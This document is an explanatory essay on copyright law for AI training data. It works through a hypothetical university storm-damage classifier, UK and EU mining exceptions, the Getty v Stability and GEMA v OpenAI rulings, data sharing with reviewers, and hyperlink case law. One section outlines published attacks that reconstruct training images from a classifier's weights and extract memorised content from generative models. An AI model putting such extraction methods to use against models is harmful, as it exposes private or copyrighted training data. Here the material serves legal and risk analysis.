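The mining exceptions cover copies that people make to analyse works. If a finished classifier is itself a copy of its training photographs, everyone who downloads it copies those photographs again, and a university that puts it online communicates them to the public. If it isn't a copy, photographers have no rights over the classifier, and the university can publish or sell it much like any other software. Courts in London and Munich gave conflicting answers a week apart in November 2025, but both cases concerned generative AI, which works differently from a classifier.

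### What the weights hold

Suppose the storm classifier has 25 million weights, a common size, which fill a file of about 100 megabytes. The 180,000 training pictures contain 150,528 numbers each, or about 27 billion in total, which is more than a thousand for every weight. During training, every picture slightly adjusts millions of shared weights, rather than a group set aside for that picture, and the next batch adjusts them again.

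The trained weights mostly retain what many pictures have in common. Some weights respond to edges and changes of colour. Others combine these into larger patterns, such as a dark, ragged patch in a regular row of tiles. The patterns aren't always the ones the developers wanted. Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that a classifier had learned to recognise horses partly by a source tag on many of the horse pictures. The storm classifier could make the same mistake with an agency's watermark if most of the agency's pictures show damage.

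*Lost in (incidental) memorization* cites a rough estimate, from 2025 research, that language models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. If the same figure held for the storm classifier, it could memorise about 11 megabytes, or some 60 bytes per photograph. A small compressed photograph takes up about 15,000 bytes, so the classifier can't contain the whole collection, but this arithmetic doesn't rule out that it contains a few hundred of the pictures.

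The classifier's output is also very different from an image generator's. The team gives the classifier a photograph and gets back a label and a score, such as "damaged, 0.93". An image generator takes a written description and returns a whole picture, so it has to learn in some detail what skies, bricks and faces look like. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues took the captions of 350,000 images that appeared especially often in the training data of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They generated 500 pictures from each caption and found near-copies of 94 training images. Nobody can get copies out of the storm classifier this way, because it doesn't produce pictures.

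### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, in London. Its main claim was that Stability had copied its photographs for training, but by the trial Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains that Getty's database right claim ended with the training claim. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* reports that Getty also dropped its copyright claim about the model's output after Stability blocked the relevant prompts.

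The High Court therefore didn't decide whether training infringes copyright. The judge, Joanna Smith, wrote that Getty might be able to bring that claim in the country where the training took place (SiliconANGLE, 2025). When she later gave Getty permission to appeal, she had wording added to the order to make clear that she hadn't ruled on whether training infringes (Mondaq). A company that trains a model in the UK therefore can't rely on Stability's victory.

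Getty's remaining claim was for secondary infringement, which concerns people who import or deal in infringing copies that already exist. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), Getty had to prove that Stability had imported the model into the UK or dealt in it there, that the model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that Stability knew or had reason to believe that it was an infringing copy.

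Getty lost this claim, but the judge agreed with it on several points. She accepted that an article can be intangible, so a file of weights qualifies. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, she also held that making the weights available for download in the UK amounted to importation once people there downloaded them. If the model had been an infringing copy, Stability would have had reason to know it, partly because its staff had discussed how often Getty's watermarks appeared.

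The claim failed because the judge held that "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy". Training on Getty's photographs had altered the weights, but the finished model didn't store any of the photographs. In *Sony v Ball* (2004), the High Court had treated a memory chip as an infringing copy for as long as it held part of a computer game, but on the judge's findings, Stable Diffusion's weights had never held a photograph.

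Getty has a respectable argument against this. Under section 27(3) of the CDPA, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty claimed that Stability would have infringed its copyright by making the weights in the UK (Adde, 2026). The section refers to how an article is made and doesn't mention what it contains. Getty argues on appeal that an "infringing copy" needn't be an actual copy, and the judge gave permission to appeal because the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and for software generally (Tobitt, 2025).

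The Court of Appeal heard the case in November 2026, and Hogan Lovells list the appeal as pending. The judge's reading seems to me to fit ordinary English better.

If an engineer uses an infringing photocopy of a textbook to design a bridge, the bridge is not itself a copy of the book.

A win for Getty would matter to the storm project because the Hamburg partner does most of the training. When Leeds downloads the finished weights, a court would have to decide whether making them in the UK would have infringed copyright. For non-commercial research, it probably would not have, because of the exception in section 29A. But the UK has no equivalent to Article 4, so a commercial classifier that a company lawfully trained in Germany under that article could become an infringing copy when it is downloaded in Leeds.

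### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, the German music rights society, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained its models on them. When GEMA's lawyers asked simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, ChatGPT returned slightly altered versions of the lyrics. The lawyers had switched off online search in the customised chatbots they used, so the words had to come from the model.

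The regional court found for GEMA on 11 November 2025. According to the headnotes in LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a court can establish memorisation by comparing the original with the model's answer to a simple prompt. The memorised lyrics were reproductions because the model held them in a fixed form and people could perceive them indirectly, through the chatbot. GEMA didn't have to show where in the model each song was.

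OpenAI had argued that its models only reflect relationships and patterns learned from the training data as a whole. Similar reasoning succeeded in London. The Munich judges thought it did not matter whether this was called storing or learning, because the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the model (datenrecht.ch's translation).

The court also held that the general mining exception didn't cover the memorised lyrics. The exception covers copying to build the training data, but a copy that stays in the model does more than prepare for analysis. According to one headnote, the exception doesn't cover copying during training at all. If that were right, Hamburg could build its collection but not train on it. Open Future reads the ruling more narrowly, with the exceptions still covering training without memorisation. That reading fits the dispute better, because GEMA complained about lyrics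 that the models had kept. The case is now before the Munich appeal court.

The same judges have since applied their reasoning to music in GEMA's case against Suno. Conventus Law reports that they held Suno had reproduced songs by memorising them in its model, and had communicated the songs to the public by offering the model. A university that published a classifier containing memorised photographs could therefore infringe both the reproduction right and the right of communication to the public.

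### Could both courts be right?

The two courts had different evidence. GEMA could show the Munich court lyrics that the model had produced, while the London judge found that Stable Diffusion stored none of Getty's works. A model can learn general patterns from most of its training data and still memorise a song that appears on hundreds of websites. But the courts' legal reasoning also conflicts, because the Munich court would treat a work as copied even if it exists only as learned patterns, as long as people can extract it.

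The Munich test makes more sense. A compressed photograph is also a set of numbers that mean nothing until software decodes them, but it is plainly a copy because anyone with ordinary software can open the picture. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) predict that, under current law, US courts will most likely adopt a similar test and find that a language model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract, though they consider this result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in several copyright cases, but had no clients as of July 2026.

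The Court of Justice of the European Union is unlikely to decide soon whether a trained model is itself a copy. Szpunar's opinion in *Like Company v Google* discusses "the trained model in itself" separately from the copying before and during training, but in a part of the case he considers hypothetical. The Court's press release leaves the trained model out. Hacker had predicted in Verfassungsblog (2025) that the Court could probably avoid the question, although he thought it reasonable to argue that a model can be a copy.

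### Getting photographs back out of a classifier

Under the Munich test, the storm classifier is a copy only of photographs that people can recover from it. Users cannot prompt it for a picture, so recovering one means attacking the weights. Researchers have tried such attacks for more than a decade.

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart published an early attack on face recognition models in 2015, using a database of 400 photographs of 40 people. Their software started with a blank image and repeatedly changed the pixels to raise the model's confidence score for a particular person. The resulting face was blurred, but skilled crowd workers could use it to pick the right person from a line-up with 95% accuracy.

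This worked because each category contained only one person's face. The attack recovers what a category looks like in general, not a particular photograph. On the storm classifier's "damaged" category, which covers tens of thousands of different buildings, it would probably produce something like a texture of rubble and broken tiles.

Haim and colleagues recovered actual training pictures in 2022. They trained small networks, with about 4 million weights, to sort 500 tiny colour pictures into vehicles and animals. Their attack relied on a mathematical result about networks that have trained until they classify every picture correctly and then kept going. The weights of such a network tend towards a sum of contributions from the training pictures:

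weights ≈ λ₁y₁g₁ + λ₂y₂g₂ + … + λₙyₙgₙ

Here, yᵢ is 1 or −1 depending on the picture's label, and gᵢ measures how the network's score for picture i would change if each weight changed slightly. λᵢ is zero for pictures the network finds easy, so only the difficult ones contribute. The attacker knows the weights, starts with random noise in place of the pictures, and adjusts the noise until the two sides of the equation match. The attack recovered a significant fraction of the training pictures, many of them clearly recognisable.

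The attack was easier because there were more weights than unknown values. Each picture was 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values, so the attacker had to work out about 1.5 million unknown values from 4 million weights. The storm project has 27 billion unknown values and 25 million weights. Even if only the difficult pictures mattered, that many weights could determine only about 166 full pictures by this method.

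Later experiments extended the attack, but not nearly enough to show that it would work on the storm classifier. In 2023, Buzaglo and colleagues reported preliminary success with 5,000 pictures in 100 categories. The storm project has 36 times as many training pictures, each with 49 times as many values. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes showed in 2022 that an attacker who had all the other training pictures could reconstruct the missing one. To attack the storm classifier this way, someone would already need 179,999 of its photographs, and could probably get the last one without the classifier.

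The most relevant experiment for many real projects is by Oz and colleagues (2024). Developers often take a large network that someone else has trained and add a small classifier that learns from the network's numerical summary of each picture. The researchers recovered these summaries from the small classifier and turned them back into fairly detailed images. They described earlier attacks as restricted to very small models, small training sets and low-resolution images. Their method worked on higher-resolution images, but it doesn't show that anyone could recover photographs from a classifier trained on 180,000 of them.

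Reconstruction attacks may improve, and an unusual photograph that appears 300 times in the collection is at higher risk than average. The team can reduce the risk by removing duplicates and stopping training when accuracy on the 20,000 held-back pictures no longer improves. It could also try a reconstruction attack itself before publishing the classifier, and keep the results in case a photographer complains.

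A large gap between accuracy on training and held-back pictures shows that the classifier has memorised something, but not necessarily photographs. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that ordinary networks could learn random labels for 50,000 pictures. To do that, a network has to tell the pictures apart, which takes much less information than reproducing them.

On this evidence, an ordinary storm classifier isn't a copy under either court's approach. The London court would find no stored photographs in it, and the Munich court would find none that a simple request could retrieve. The answer might be different if an attack recovered a recognisable picture, but even then the attacker would have needed specialised software and much more effort than it takes to ask a chatbot for a song.

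Some classifiers contain their training data. A nearest-neighbour classifier compares each new picture with stored examples and gives it the label of the closest ones. If those examples are the photographs themselves, anyone who publishes the classifier also publishes the photographs. If someone leaves a folder of sample pictures in the download, those pictures are published too.

### Reusing the stored photographs

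Suppose the Leeds team has finished its research and an insurer wants the classifier. The law treats the team's two assets, the folder of photographs and the file of weights, very differently.

In the UK, section 29A(2) of the CDPA bars a spin-out from retraining its product on the folder. It also bars the spin-out from testing a new version on the 20,000 held-back pictures before sale, because testing a product is also a commercial use. Under section 29A(3), a copy that the team sells or offers for sale becomes an infringing copy.

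Hamburg's position is similar if it relied on Article 3, which lets research organisations keep their copies for scientific research. A German spin-out could download the photographs again under Article 4, but it would have to respect any opt-outs that owners had added since the original research. If 60,000 of the photographs now carried an opt-out, the spin-out would have to replace them or train on a smaller set.

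### Reusing the weights

If the weights aren't a copy, section 29A(2) doesn't apply to them, and neither section 29A nor Article 3 contains a separate rule about the results of an analysis. The university could then license the classifier to the insurer without asking the photographers, just as it could sell a report on which roofs survive storms.

This depends on the original copying being lawful. If emails show that the Leeds team had promised the classifier to the insurer before downloading the pictures, photographers could claim damages or a share of the profits for the copying, even if the weights don't infringe copyright. Records from the start of the project that show the copying was lawful are therefore valuable to a spin-out's investors.

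| What happens next | The stored photographs | The weights, if they aren't a copy |
|---|---|---|
| The university puts the classifier online for free | Must stay out of the download | The university may publish them |
| The university licenses the classifier to an insurer | The insurer can't have them without the owners' permission | Allowed, but in the UK an earlier commercial plan may make the original copying unlawful |
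| A spin-out sells the classifier | The spin-out can't use them to test or improve it | The spin-out needs the university's agreement |
| A spin-out builds a better version | It needs licences in the UK, or fresh copies under Article 4 in Germany | It may start from the old weights and train them further on pictures it can lawfully use |

The route in the last row is the most practical for a small company. The classifier already recognises most kinds of damage, so the spin-out might need only 5,000 licensed photographs to adapt it to, say, flooded basements. But if the university built its classifier on top of somebody else's network, the spin-out also has to check that network's licence, which may forbid commercial use.

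Contracts can restrict how the weights are used even where copyright doesn't. Suppose Leeds subscribed to a picture agency whose terms forbid selling any model trained on its archive. Section 29A(5) overrides terms that prevent or restrict the copying, but arguably not a ban on selling the resulting model. The university should reread its subscriptions before it licenses the classifier.

A university may choose to publish the weights for non-commercial use only. Copyright law doesn't require this if the weights aren't a copy, and the restriction wouldn't make unlawful training lawful. But it would be some evidence that the university wasn't trying to supply businesses.

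### Can companies use universities to get around the law?

Critics say this lets companies obtain through universities what they couldn't lawfully copy themselves. The writer Andy Baio called it "data laundering" in 2022. One of his examples was a video generator that Meta had trained partly on millions of Shutterstock clips, which Oxford researchers had collected for academic use.

In that example, a company used the collected material itself. UK law already deals with this, at least on paper, because section 29A(2) forbids a university to hand over its copies. The harder case is a company that takes only the trained weights. An insurer in Leeds would need permission to train its own classifier on 200,000 photographs. If it licenses the university's finished classifier instead, it gets nearly everything it wanted without paying the photographers.

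The usual reply is that copyright protects photographs but not what people learn from them. Companies have long used the results of academic research, and a builder who reads a paper about storm damage doesn't owe anything to the photographers whose pictures the researchers studied. A rule that covered the weights wherever they were used would also be very hard to apply. The university would have to trace 200,000 owners before a business could use its classifier, and a council's contractor might need a licence to use it to decide which roofs to repair first.

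This reply is convincing for the storm classifier but much weaker for an image generator, which gives the company a machine that competes with the people whose work trained it. The photographers' loss comes from the weights, not the stored copies, so a rule that covers only the copies does not address most of the harm.

The critics are also right about exclusive licences. If an insurer pays a German public university for an exclusive licence to a classifier, the owners of the training pictures can't opt out, though they could have if the insurer had trained the classifier itself. The EU could fix this by applying the general exception, with its opt-outs, whenever a sponsor has bought exclusive rights to the model in advance. Universities could still publish their classifiers for everyone, including companies.

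## Keeping the images and giving copies to colleagues or reviewers

The Leeds team can probably publish its classifier, but other researchers will want the photographs too. A reviewer may suspect that many of the roofs labelled "damaged" are merely old, and another group may want to train a different classifier on the same pictures. The mining exceptions let the team copy photographs to analyse them, but not publish the copies, and even sending them to one colleague can infringe copyright.

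Article 3 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), the DSM Directive, covers only copying works and extracting material from databases, not communicating works to the public, so many researchers publish a link dataset instead of the images. The distinction makes sense because a copy on a university disk doesn't replace a sale, but once an image is online, a newspaper or a roofing company can download it instead of paying the photographer.

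### What Leeds may do with its copies

Section 29A(2) of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* makes it an infringement to transfer a copy "to any other person" unless the copyright owner authorises it. It has no exemption for other academics. *Copyright and AI* (2025), from the Glasgow research centre CREATe, calls this a key obstacle because it stops universities sharing training data even with each other.

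It is unclear who counts as "any other person". A librarian who downloads pictures for a doctoral student must be able to hand them over, since letting one person copy for another would otherwise be pointless. One could argue that a co-author in York is in the same position as the student if Leeds made the copies for her from the start. But the Intellectual Property Office tells researchers that they can't share mining copies in any way, and LSE's *Text and data mining (TDM) guidance* gives its staff the same advice, so Leeds would be unwise to rely on this argument to share 200,000 photographs.

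It would be better for the co-author to download the pictures herself from the team's list of addresses and rely on section 29A for her own copies. She could also visit Leeds and use its computers, or send her code for the team to run. The University of Sheffield mentions a Copyright Licensing Agency licence that lets two universities that both hold it share a couple of journal articles or a book chapter, but not a large collection.

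Sending the folder to a peer reviewer is also a transfer, and the older fair dealing exception doesn't help much. Under section 29(3) of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, copying on a researcher's behalf isn't fair dealing if the person doing it knows that more than one person will receive much the same material at about the same time for much the same purpose, and most papers have at least two reviewers. Even with one reviewer, the exception may not apply, because the team would be copying whole photographs and checking somebody else's paper may not count as the reviewer's own research.

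A reviewer rarely needs copies of the pictures. The team can supply the addresses and labels of 300 randomly chosen pictures, which the reviewer can open in a browser. If 12 of those labels are wrong, the error rate in the whole collection is probably between 2% and 7%. Being allowed to analyse the pictures doesn't mean the team can print them in its article. The Intellectual Property Office thinks the exception for quotation would cover a photograph only in exceptional circumstances, since photographers make money by licensing pictures for publication. The team could use its own photographs for the figures.

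Uploading the files to an outside **data repository** is also a transfer, because the repository receives a copy even if it keeps them locked. Leeds can store the folder in its own closed archive and deposit the labels, code and results elsewhere. According to Sheffield, funders' archiving rules apply to data derived from mining but not to the copied material.

It is harder to say whether storing the pictures with a **cloud provider** transfers them. The files end up on the provider's disks, but this doesn't seem to be a transfer, because the provider is only supplying storage. Few people would say they had transferred their papers to the owner of a rented storage unit. This reading is more convincing if Leeds encrypts the files and keeps the key, and much less so if the contract lets the provider use the files to improve its own products. Using a server in the UK would also avoid making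 copies under another country's law.

Section 29A sets no deadline for deleting the copies, so the team can keep them to check its results. It could probably also use them in a second non-commercial project, because section 29A(2) restricts the purpose of the use without mentioning a particular study. Sheffield considers secure, private storage for verification generally low-risk. But some subscription contracts require deletion when a project ends. Sheffield treats those terms as binding, which is probably right because they don't restrict making copies.

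### Storage under Articles 3 and 4

Hamburg has a clearer right to keep its copies. Article 3(2) of the DSM Directive lets research organisations retain copies for scientific research, "including for the verification of research results", if they store them with appropriate security. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* explains that the data behind empirical research generally needs to remain available so that others can corroborate the findings. Hamburg should therefore still be able to rerun its tests if someone challenges the storm classifier's accuracy in 2031.

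The Directive doesn't define appropriate security. A password-protected server that records who opens the files would be a sensible minimum, and a public web folder with an obscure address would not be enough. Under the preamble, member states may appoint trusted bodies to store the copies, but such arrangements must not unduly restrict the exception.

German law lets research organisations keep the copies for as long as they need them for the research or for checking its quality. Section 60d also allows individual researchers to copy images for mining, but it gives them no express right to keep the copies.

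A company has less freedom, because Article 4(2) lets it keep copies only for mining and doesn't mention verification as a separate reason. Austria has much the same rule in section 42h of its Copyright Act (JUSLINE, *§ 42h UrhG Text- und Data-Mining*). In Germany or Austria, a company that expects a reviewer to question its results should finish its checks before deleting the images, and keep the test scores.

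### Colleagues and reviewers in Germany

Article 3 gives a right to store copies but not to show them to other people. The Directive's preamble leaves peer review and joint research to Article 5(3)(a) of the InfoSoc Directive, which allows member states to create an exception for non-commercial scientific research. That exception can cover communication to the public as well as copying. Because it is optional, researchers who want to share images have to check each country's law.

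Germany used this option. It has allowed researchers to mine texts and data since March 2018 (Heesen and Jüngels, 2021, *Der Regierungsentwurf der Text und Data Mining-Schranken*). Section 60d(4) now allows sharing with two groups. The first is "a specifically delimited circle of persons for their joint scientific research", in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation. The second is individual outsiders who check the quality of the research.

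Six named people working on the storm project would be a delimited circle, and two reviewers chosen by a journal would be individual outsiders. A website that gives the pictures to any scientist who registers wouldn't fit either description. Access must end when the joint research or review ends, so temporary logins are safer than copies sent on a hard disk.

When Hamburg shares the pictures, it must name the source and the photographer unless this is impossible. It may also have to pay, because section 60h exempts copies made for research mining from the usual payments to authors but doesn't mention sharing those copies under section 60d(4). On that wording, a collecting society could claim a fee from the university, which could pay at a flat rate.

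The sharing must also be for non-commercial purposes. A public university that has promised an insurer an exclusive licence to the classifier might still be allowed to copy the pictures, but it would have a weak legal case for sending them to research partners.

The same four recipients get rather different answers in the two countries:

| Who would receive the pictures | From Leeds | From Hamburg, for non-commercial research |
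|---|---|---|
| Co-author at another university | No, on the usual reading of section 29A(2) | Yes, during the joint project |
| Peer reviewer | No | Yes, during the review |
| Outside data repository | No, even if the files are locked | Not for public release; locked storage is arguable if only permitted people have access |
| Cloud provider | Probably yes, if it only stores the files | Probably yes; the Directive's preamble allows the use of private partners' technology |

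The German approach is better because a reviewer who looks at the pictures for three weeks does photographers almost no harm, and may catch a mistake that would otherwise mislead the classifier's users. ALLEA (2026), the federation of European academies of sciences and humanities, has asked EU legislators to preserve or improve Article 3 as they review the Directive. Making the German sharing rule compulsory for all member states would be a useful improvement.

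### Between Leeds and Hamburg

Leeds may not send Hamburg the photographs it copied under section 29A unless the owners agree, and Germany's rule on joint research doesn't change that. So the original plan has to change, because it had Leeds download the collection and pass it on for training. Leeds can still send pictures whose licences allow sharing.

Hamburg can probably send its photographs to Leeds. If it is a non-commercial research organisation, section 60d(4) allows it to share them within the joint project, and the wording doesn't limit sharing to people in Germany. Leeds makes new copies in the UK when it receives the files, and these need their own legal basis. Section 29A(1) can provide one if the Leeds researchers have lawful access to the works and meet the other conditions. Section 29A(2) doesn't prohibit Hamburg's transfer, because it applies only to copies made under section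 29A, and Hamburg made its copies under German law.

No court seems to have considered this arrangement, and it works only for pictures that Leeds may view itself. If 8,000 photographs are behind a paywall and only Hamburg subscribes, Hamburg should leave them out. The copyright scholar Martin Senftleben has proposed that one institution's lawful access be enough for all partners in a joint project. That would be a sensible clarification of EU law, but UK courts wouldn't have to follow it.

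The safest arrangement is for Hamburg to download and store the collection and for the Leeds researchers to run their experiments there through a remote login, which avoids storing a second collection in the UK. If Hamburg is a company relying on Article 4, neither partner can give its copies to the other, because section 60d(4) doesn't apply to the company. Each partner then has to collect its own images, and Leeds can run code for Hamburg only if the work remains non-commercial.

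### Images under open licences

The team could avoid most of these restrictions by using photographs whose owners already allow sharing. Google's Open Images dataset contains about 9 million photographs from Flickr, all listed under a Creative Commons licence that requires attribution but allows commercial use. A team that follows the licence terms can copy these photographs, publish them and give them to reviewers without relying on a copyright exception.

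Attribution means naming the photographer and linking to the licence, usually along with the title and source. Open Images provides the author, title and licence address for each picture in a spreadsheet. The storm team could do the same and note which pictures it had cropped. A user who breaks the licence terms loses the licence. Version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licences restores it if the user corrects the breach within 30 days of discovering it, but version 2.0, which Open Images lists for its pictures, has no such provision.

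A picture's licence label may be false. Anyone can upload a press photograph to Flickr and mark it as openly licensed, but only the copyright owner can grant a licence. Google doesn't guarantee the licence status of the pictures in Open Images and tells users to check it themselves. If 1% of 200,000 labels were false, the team would publish 2,000 photographs without permission, and its good faith wouldn't make that lawful. The team can reduce the number of false labels by searching for earlier copies and excluding accounts that upload pictures from several agencies. It should also save the licence page for each picture, since the uploader may later change the label.

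The risk is lower if all the pictures come from one known owner. The xBD dataset, for example, contains Maxar satellite images from before and after disasters, with labels for more than 850,000 buildings, and has a non-commercial Creative Commons licence. Researchers who study damage from above may not need to collect anything else. But satellite images can't show a cracked wall under an intact roof, and the Leeds team would probably find far fewer than 200,000 openly licensed pictures taken from the street. If most of those came from hobby photographers, the classifier might learn more about picturesque ruins than about ordinary damaged houses.

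### Access under a signed agreement

Many research groups publish a description of their dataset but release the files only to people who sign an agreement. The best-known example is ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled pictures maintained by researchers at Princeton and Stanford. Users must agree to use the files only for non-commercial research and education, and may share them with colleagues who accept the same terms. The universities don't promise that the pictures are free of copyright claims, and users agree to defend the ImageNet team against claims arising from their use of the pictures.

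An agreement like this keeps the pictures off the open web and gives the team a record of who has them. The team can also require users to delete a photograph if its owner complains. But neither the team nor the user owns the copyright. Section 29A(2) requires the copyright owner to authorise the transfer, so the user's signature doesn't make it lawful. ImageNet's long use in research doesn't show that UK law allows this kind of sharing.

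In Germany, an agreement can help show that the sharing meets the conditions of section 60d(4). It might name the joint project, list its members and set an end date for their access. For an anonymous reviewer, the journal's editor could sign the agreement and pass on a temporary login, so the team wouldn't learn who the reviewer was.

A stronger version lets outsiders analyse the files without taking them away. HathiTrust, a US digital library, does this with books still in copyright. Researchers work inside a secure virtual computer, and staff check the results before releasing them. Leeds could offer something similar to visiting researchers on its own premises. Remote access is less certain, because displaying the pictures on an outsider's computer creates temporary copies there, and a court might regard that as a transfer. Having outsiders only submit code and receive accuracy scores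 largely avoids this problem, but somebody at Leeds has to run the code and check that it doesn't export the pictures.

### Numbers computed from the images

The team could also publish features, the numbers that an existing neural network computes to summarise each picture. Google did this with YouTube-8M in 2016. Its researchers took roughly one frame per second from about 8 million videos and reduced each frame to 1,024 numbers. Other researchers could then train video classifiers without downloading any videos.

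Storing 1,024 four-byte features per picture would take about 800 megabytes for the storm collection. Another group could train a simple damage classifier on these features in minutes. Leeds could also send them to Hamburg, provided the features aren't copies of the photographs. The Intellectual Property Office and LSE accept that researchers may share facts produced by mining, and a list of measurements seems closer to a fact than to a photograph.

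It is less certain that the features contain no copies of the training pictures than it is for the classifier's weights. The weights have room for only about 60 bytes per picture, but the features use about 4,000, more than a quarter of the size of a small compressed photograph. In 2016, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a network to turn features back into pictures, and found that even features from the later layers of an image classifier preserved colours and rough outlines. A blurred shape of a house probably isn't a copy, but a court that followed the Munich approach might disagree if someone recovered a recognisable photograph. The team can lower the risk by publishing fewer numbers per picture, rounding them and using only the later layers.

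Some checks are also impossible with features alone. A reviewer can't see whether a roof is damaged, or whether the classifier is reacting to an agency's watermark. Researchers can't use a better network to extract details that the first one discarded, such as thin cracks in a wall. Features are useful for repeating the last stage of training, but checking the labels or starting again requires the photographs.

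## Whether publishing links to images infringes copyright

Leeds can't give its photographs to other researchers, but it can publish links to them. A link dataset for the storm project would be a file with 200,000 rows, each containing an image address and a label such as "roof lost". Publishing the file copies no photographs, so the main question is whether it communicates them to the public. In both the UK and the EU, linking to a picture that its owner has put on an open web page almost certainly does not. Links to unauthorised copies and links that let people bypass access restrictions are riskier.

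### Links to pictures their owners have posted

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has ruled on links several times. In *Svensson v Retriever* (2014), four Swedish journalists sought compensation from Retriever, a media-monitoring company that gave its clients lists of links to articles on other sites. The journalists' articles were on a newspaper's website, where anyone could read them.

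The Court accepted part of their argument. A link gives people direct access to a work, so posting one is an act of communication even if nobody clicks on it. Retriever's potential users were a large and indefinite group, so they counted as a public. But when a link uses the same technical means as the original publication, in this case the internet, it needs the owner's permission only if it reaches a *new public*, meaning people the owner didn't take into account when authorising that publication. The newspaper's site had no access restrictions, so its public was everyone on the internet, which already included Retriever's clients.

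The storm list is similar to Retriever's lists of links, which were commercial. The CJEU also held that member states can't widen the right of communication to the public beyond its limits in EU law, so a German court can't decide that an ordinary link infringes this right.

*BestWater*, decided later in 2014, concerned embedding, where a web page displays material that comes from another site's server. A water filter company had a marketing video on YouTube, and a competitor embedded it in its own website. Fouad (2015), in *Embedding Hyperlinks to Legal Content Does Not Constitute Copyright Infringement*, explains that the Court thought *Svensson* had already settled the matter. Embedding doesn't reach a new public either, so it needs no permission. This would help Leeds if it built a page for browsing the labelled pictures, as long as the page loaded each one from its original server.

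The water-filter company also said it had never agreed to the YouTube upload. The German courts hadn't ruled on this, so the CJEU didn't consider what happens when a link leads to an unauthorised copy.

### Links to unauthorised copies

The CJEU's *GS Media BV v Sanoma Media Netherlands BV* (2016) concerned links to photographs posted online without the publisher's permission. In 2011, someone using a pseudonym sent GeenStijl, a Dutch news and gossip site with more than 230,000 visitors a day, a link to unpublished Playboy photographs on a file-storage site. Playboy's publisher, Sanoma, asked GeenStijl's parent company to keep the pictures off the site. GeenStijl published the link anyway, and after the storage site removed the files, it linked to copies elsewhere.

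The Court ruled that *Svensson* covers only works that the owner has agreed to make freely available. But it didn't want to make every link to an unauthorised copy unlawful. People who post links often can't tell who owns a picture or whether a website has a licence for it, and the page may change after they post the link.

Someone who posts a link without seeking a profit infringes only if they knew, or ought to have known, that the linked copy was unauthorised. A message from the copyright owner can be enough to give them that knowledge. If someone posts links for profit, courts presume that they knew unless they show otherwise. GS Media ran GeenStijl for profit and apparently knew that Sanoma hadn't authorised the upload, so it couldn't rebut the presumption.

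Rosati argues in *GS Media and its implications for the construction of the right of communication to the public* that the ruling made this area of law more complex and ambiguous. It does produce odd results. The same link can be lawful on a university's website but unlawful on a company's, and the university's link can become unlawful once the university is told that the picture was published without permission. But simpler rules would be worse. If ignorance were no defence, a university would have to investigate every picture before linking to it, and if links never infringed, GeenStijl could have kept linking to the leaked pictures indefinitely.

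In *Brein v Filmspeler* (2017), the CJEU applied the same approach to a physical product. Jack Wullems sold media players with software containing links to streaming sites, many of which had no permission to show the films. According to the CJEU, he advertised the players as an easy way to watch such material free on television. Supplying equipment doesn't normally count as communication to the public, but the Court held that selling this player did, because Wullems had knowingly installed links to unauthorised films that buyers would otherwise have struggled to find.

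The storm team therefore can't avoid these rules by putting its links in a downloadable file instead of on a web page. It probably doesn't matter that the addresses in a spreadsheet are plain text, because many programs make them clickable automatically and users can reach the pictures even when they aren't clickable.

### Why a repost needs permission when a link does not

In the CJEU case *Land Nordrhein-Westfalen v Renckhoff* (2018), a pupil at a German school had downloaded Dirk Renckhoff's photograph from a travel website for a presentation and credited the site beneath the picture. The school then put the presentation on its own website. The travel site had not prevented the download, but Renckhoff had given only that site permission to use the photograph. He asked for €400 in damages, and the first German court awarded him €300.

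The Court held that the school needed Renckhoff's permission. This is hard to reconcile with *Svensson*, because everyone who visited the school's website could already have seen the photograph on the travel site. The Court's best explanation is that a link leaves the photographer in control. If Renckhoff had removed his picture from the travel site, any link to it would have stopped working, but the school's copy would have stayed online. The Court also said that links help the internet function, and that the person who copied the picture to a server and posted it on another website had played a decisive part in showing it to a new public.

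This distinction is the main legal reason to publish links instead of images. If Leeds uploaded 200,000 files, it would be in the school's position, even if every picture was already free to view. But the argument about control is weaker for a link dataset than for a single link. A photographer who deletes her picture stops future users of the list from getting it, but hundreds of earlier users may already have copies. She can rely on the reproduction right against those users, since they made the copies.

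### Links that get round a barrier

Under *Svensson*, however, a link needs permission if it lets people get round a restriction that limits a work to a site's subscribers, because those people are a new public.

The CJEU's *VG Bild-Kunst v Stiftung Preußischer Kulturbesitz* (2021) extended this to restrictions on embedding. A German online cultural library displayed thumbnails with links to the original pictures on the websites of museums and other institutions. The collecting society VG Bild-Kunst would license the thumbnails only if the library used technical measures to stop other sites from framing them, which means embedding them in a way that hides their source. The Court held that framing needs permission if it circumvents such measures, because the owner has shown that the picture is meant only for one site's visitors.

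However, the owner must use an effective technological measure. A sentence in the website's terms isn't enough, because people who want to embed a picture might not be able to tell whether the owner objects. The rule for links is therefore stricter about the form of an objection than the rule for mining opt-outs, which may be valid in plain language if software can interpret it.

### Do UK courts still follow these rules?

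UK courts still follow the CJEU's case law on communication to the public in substance. The leading decision is the Court of Appeal's *Warner v TuneIn* (2021). Warner and Sony sued TuneIn, an American company whose website and apps linked UK listeners to over 100,000 internet radio stations. TuneIn asked the court to abandon that case law, or at least the *GS Media* rule, now that the UK had left the EU.

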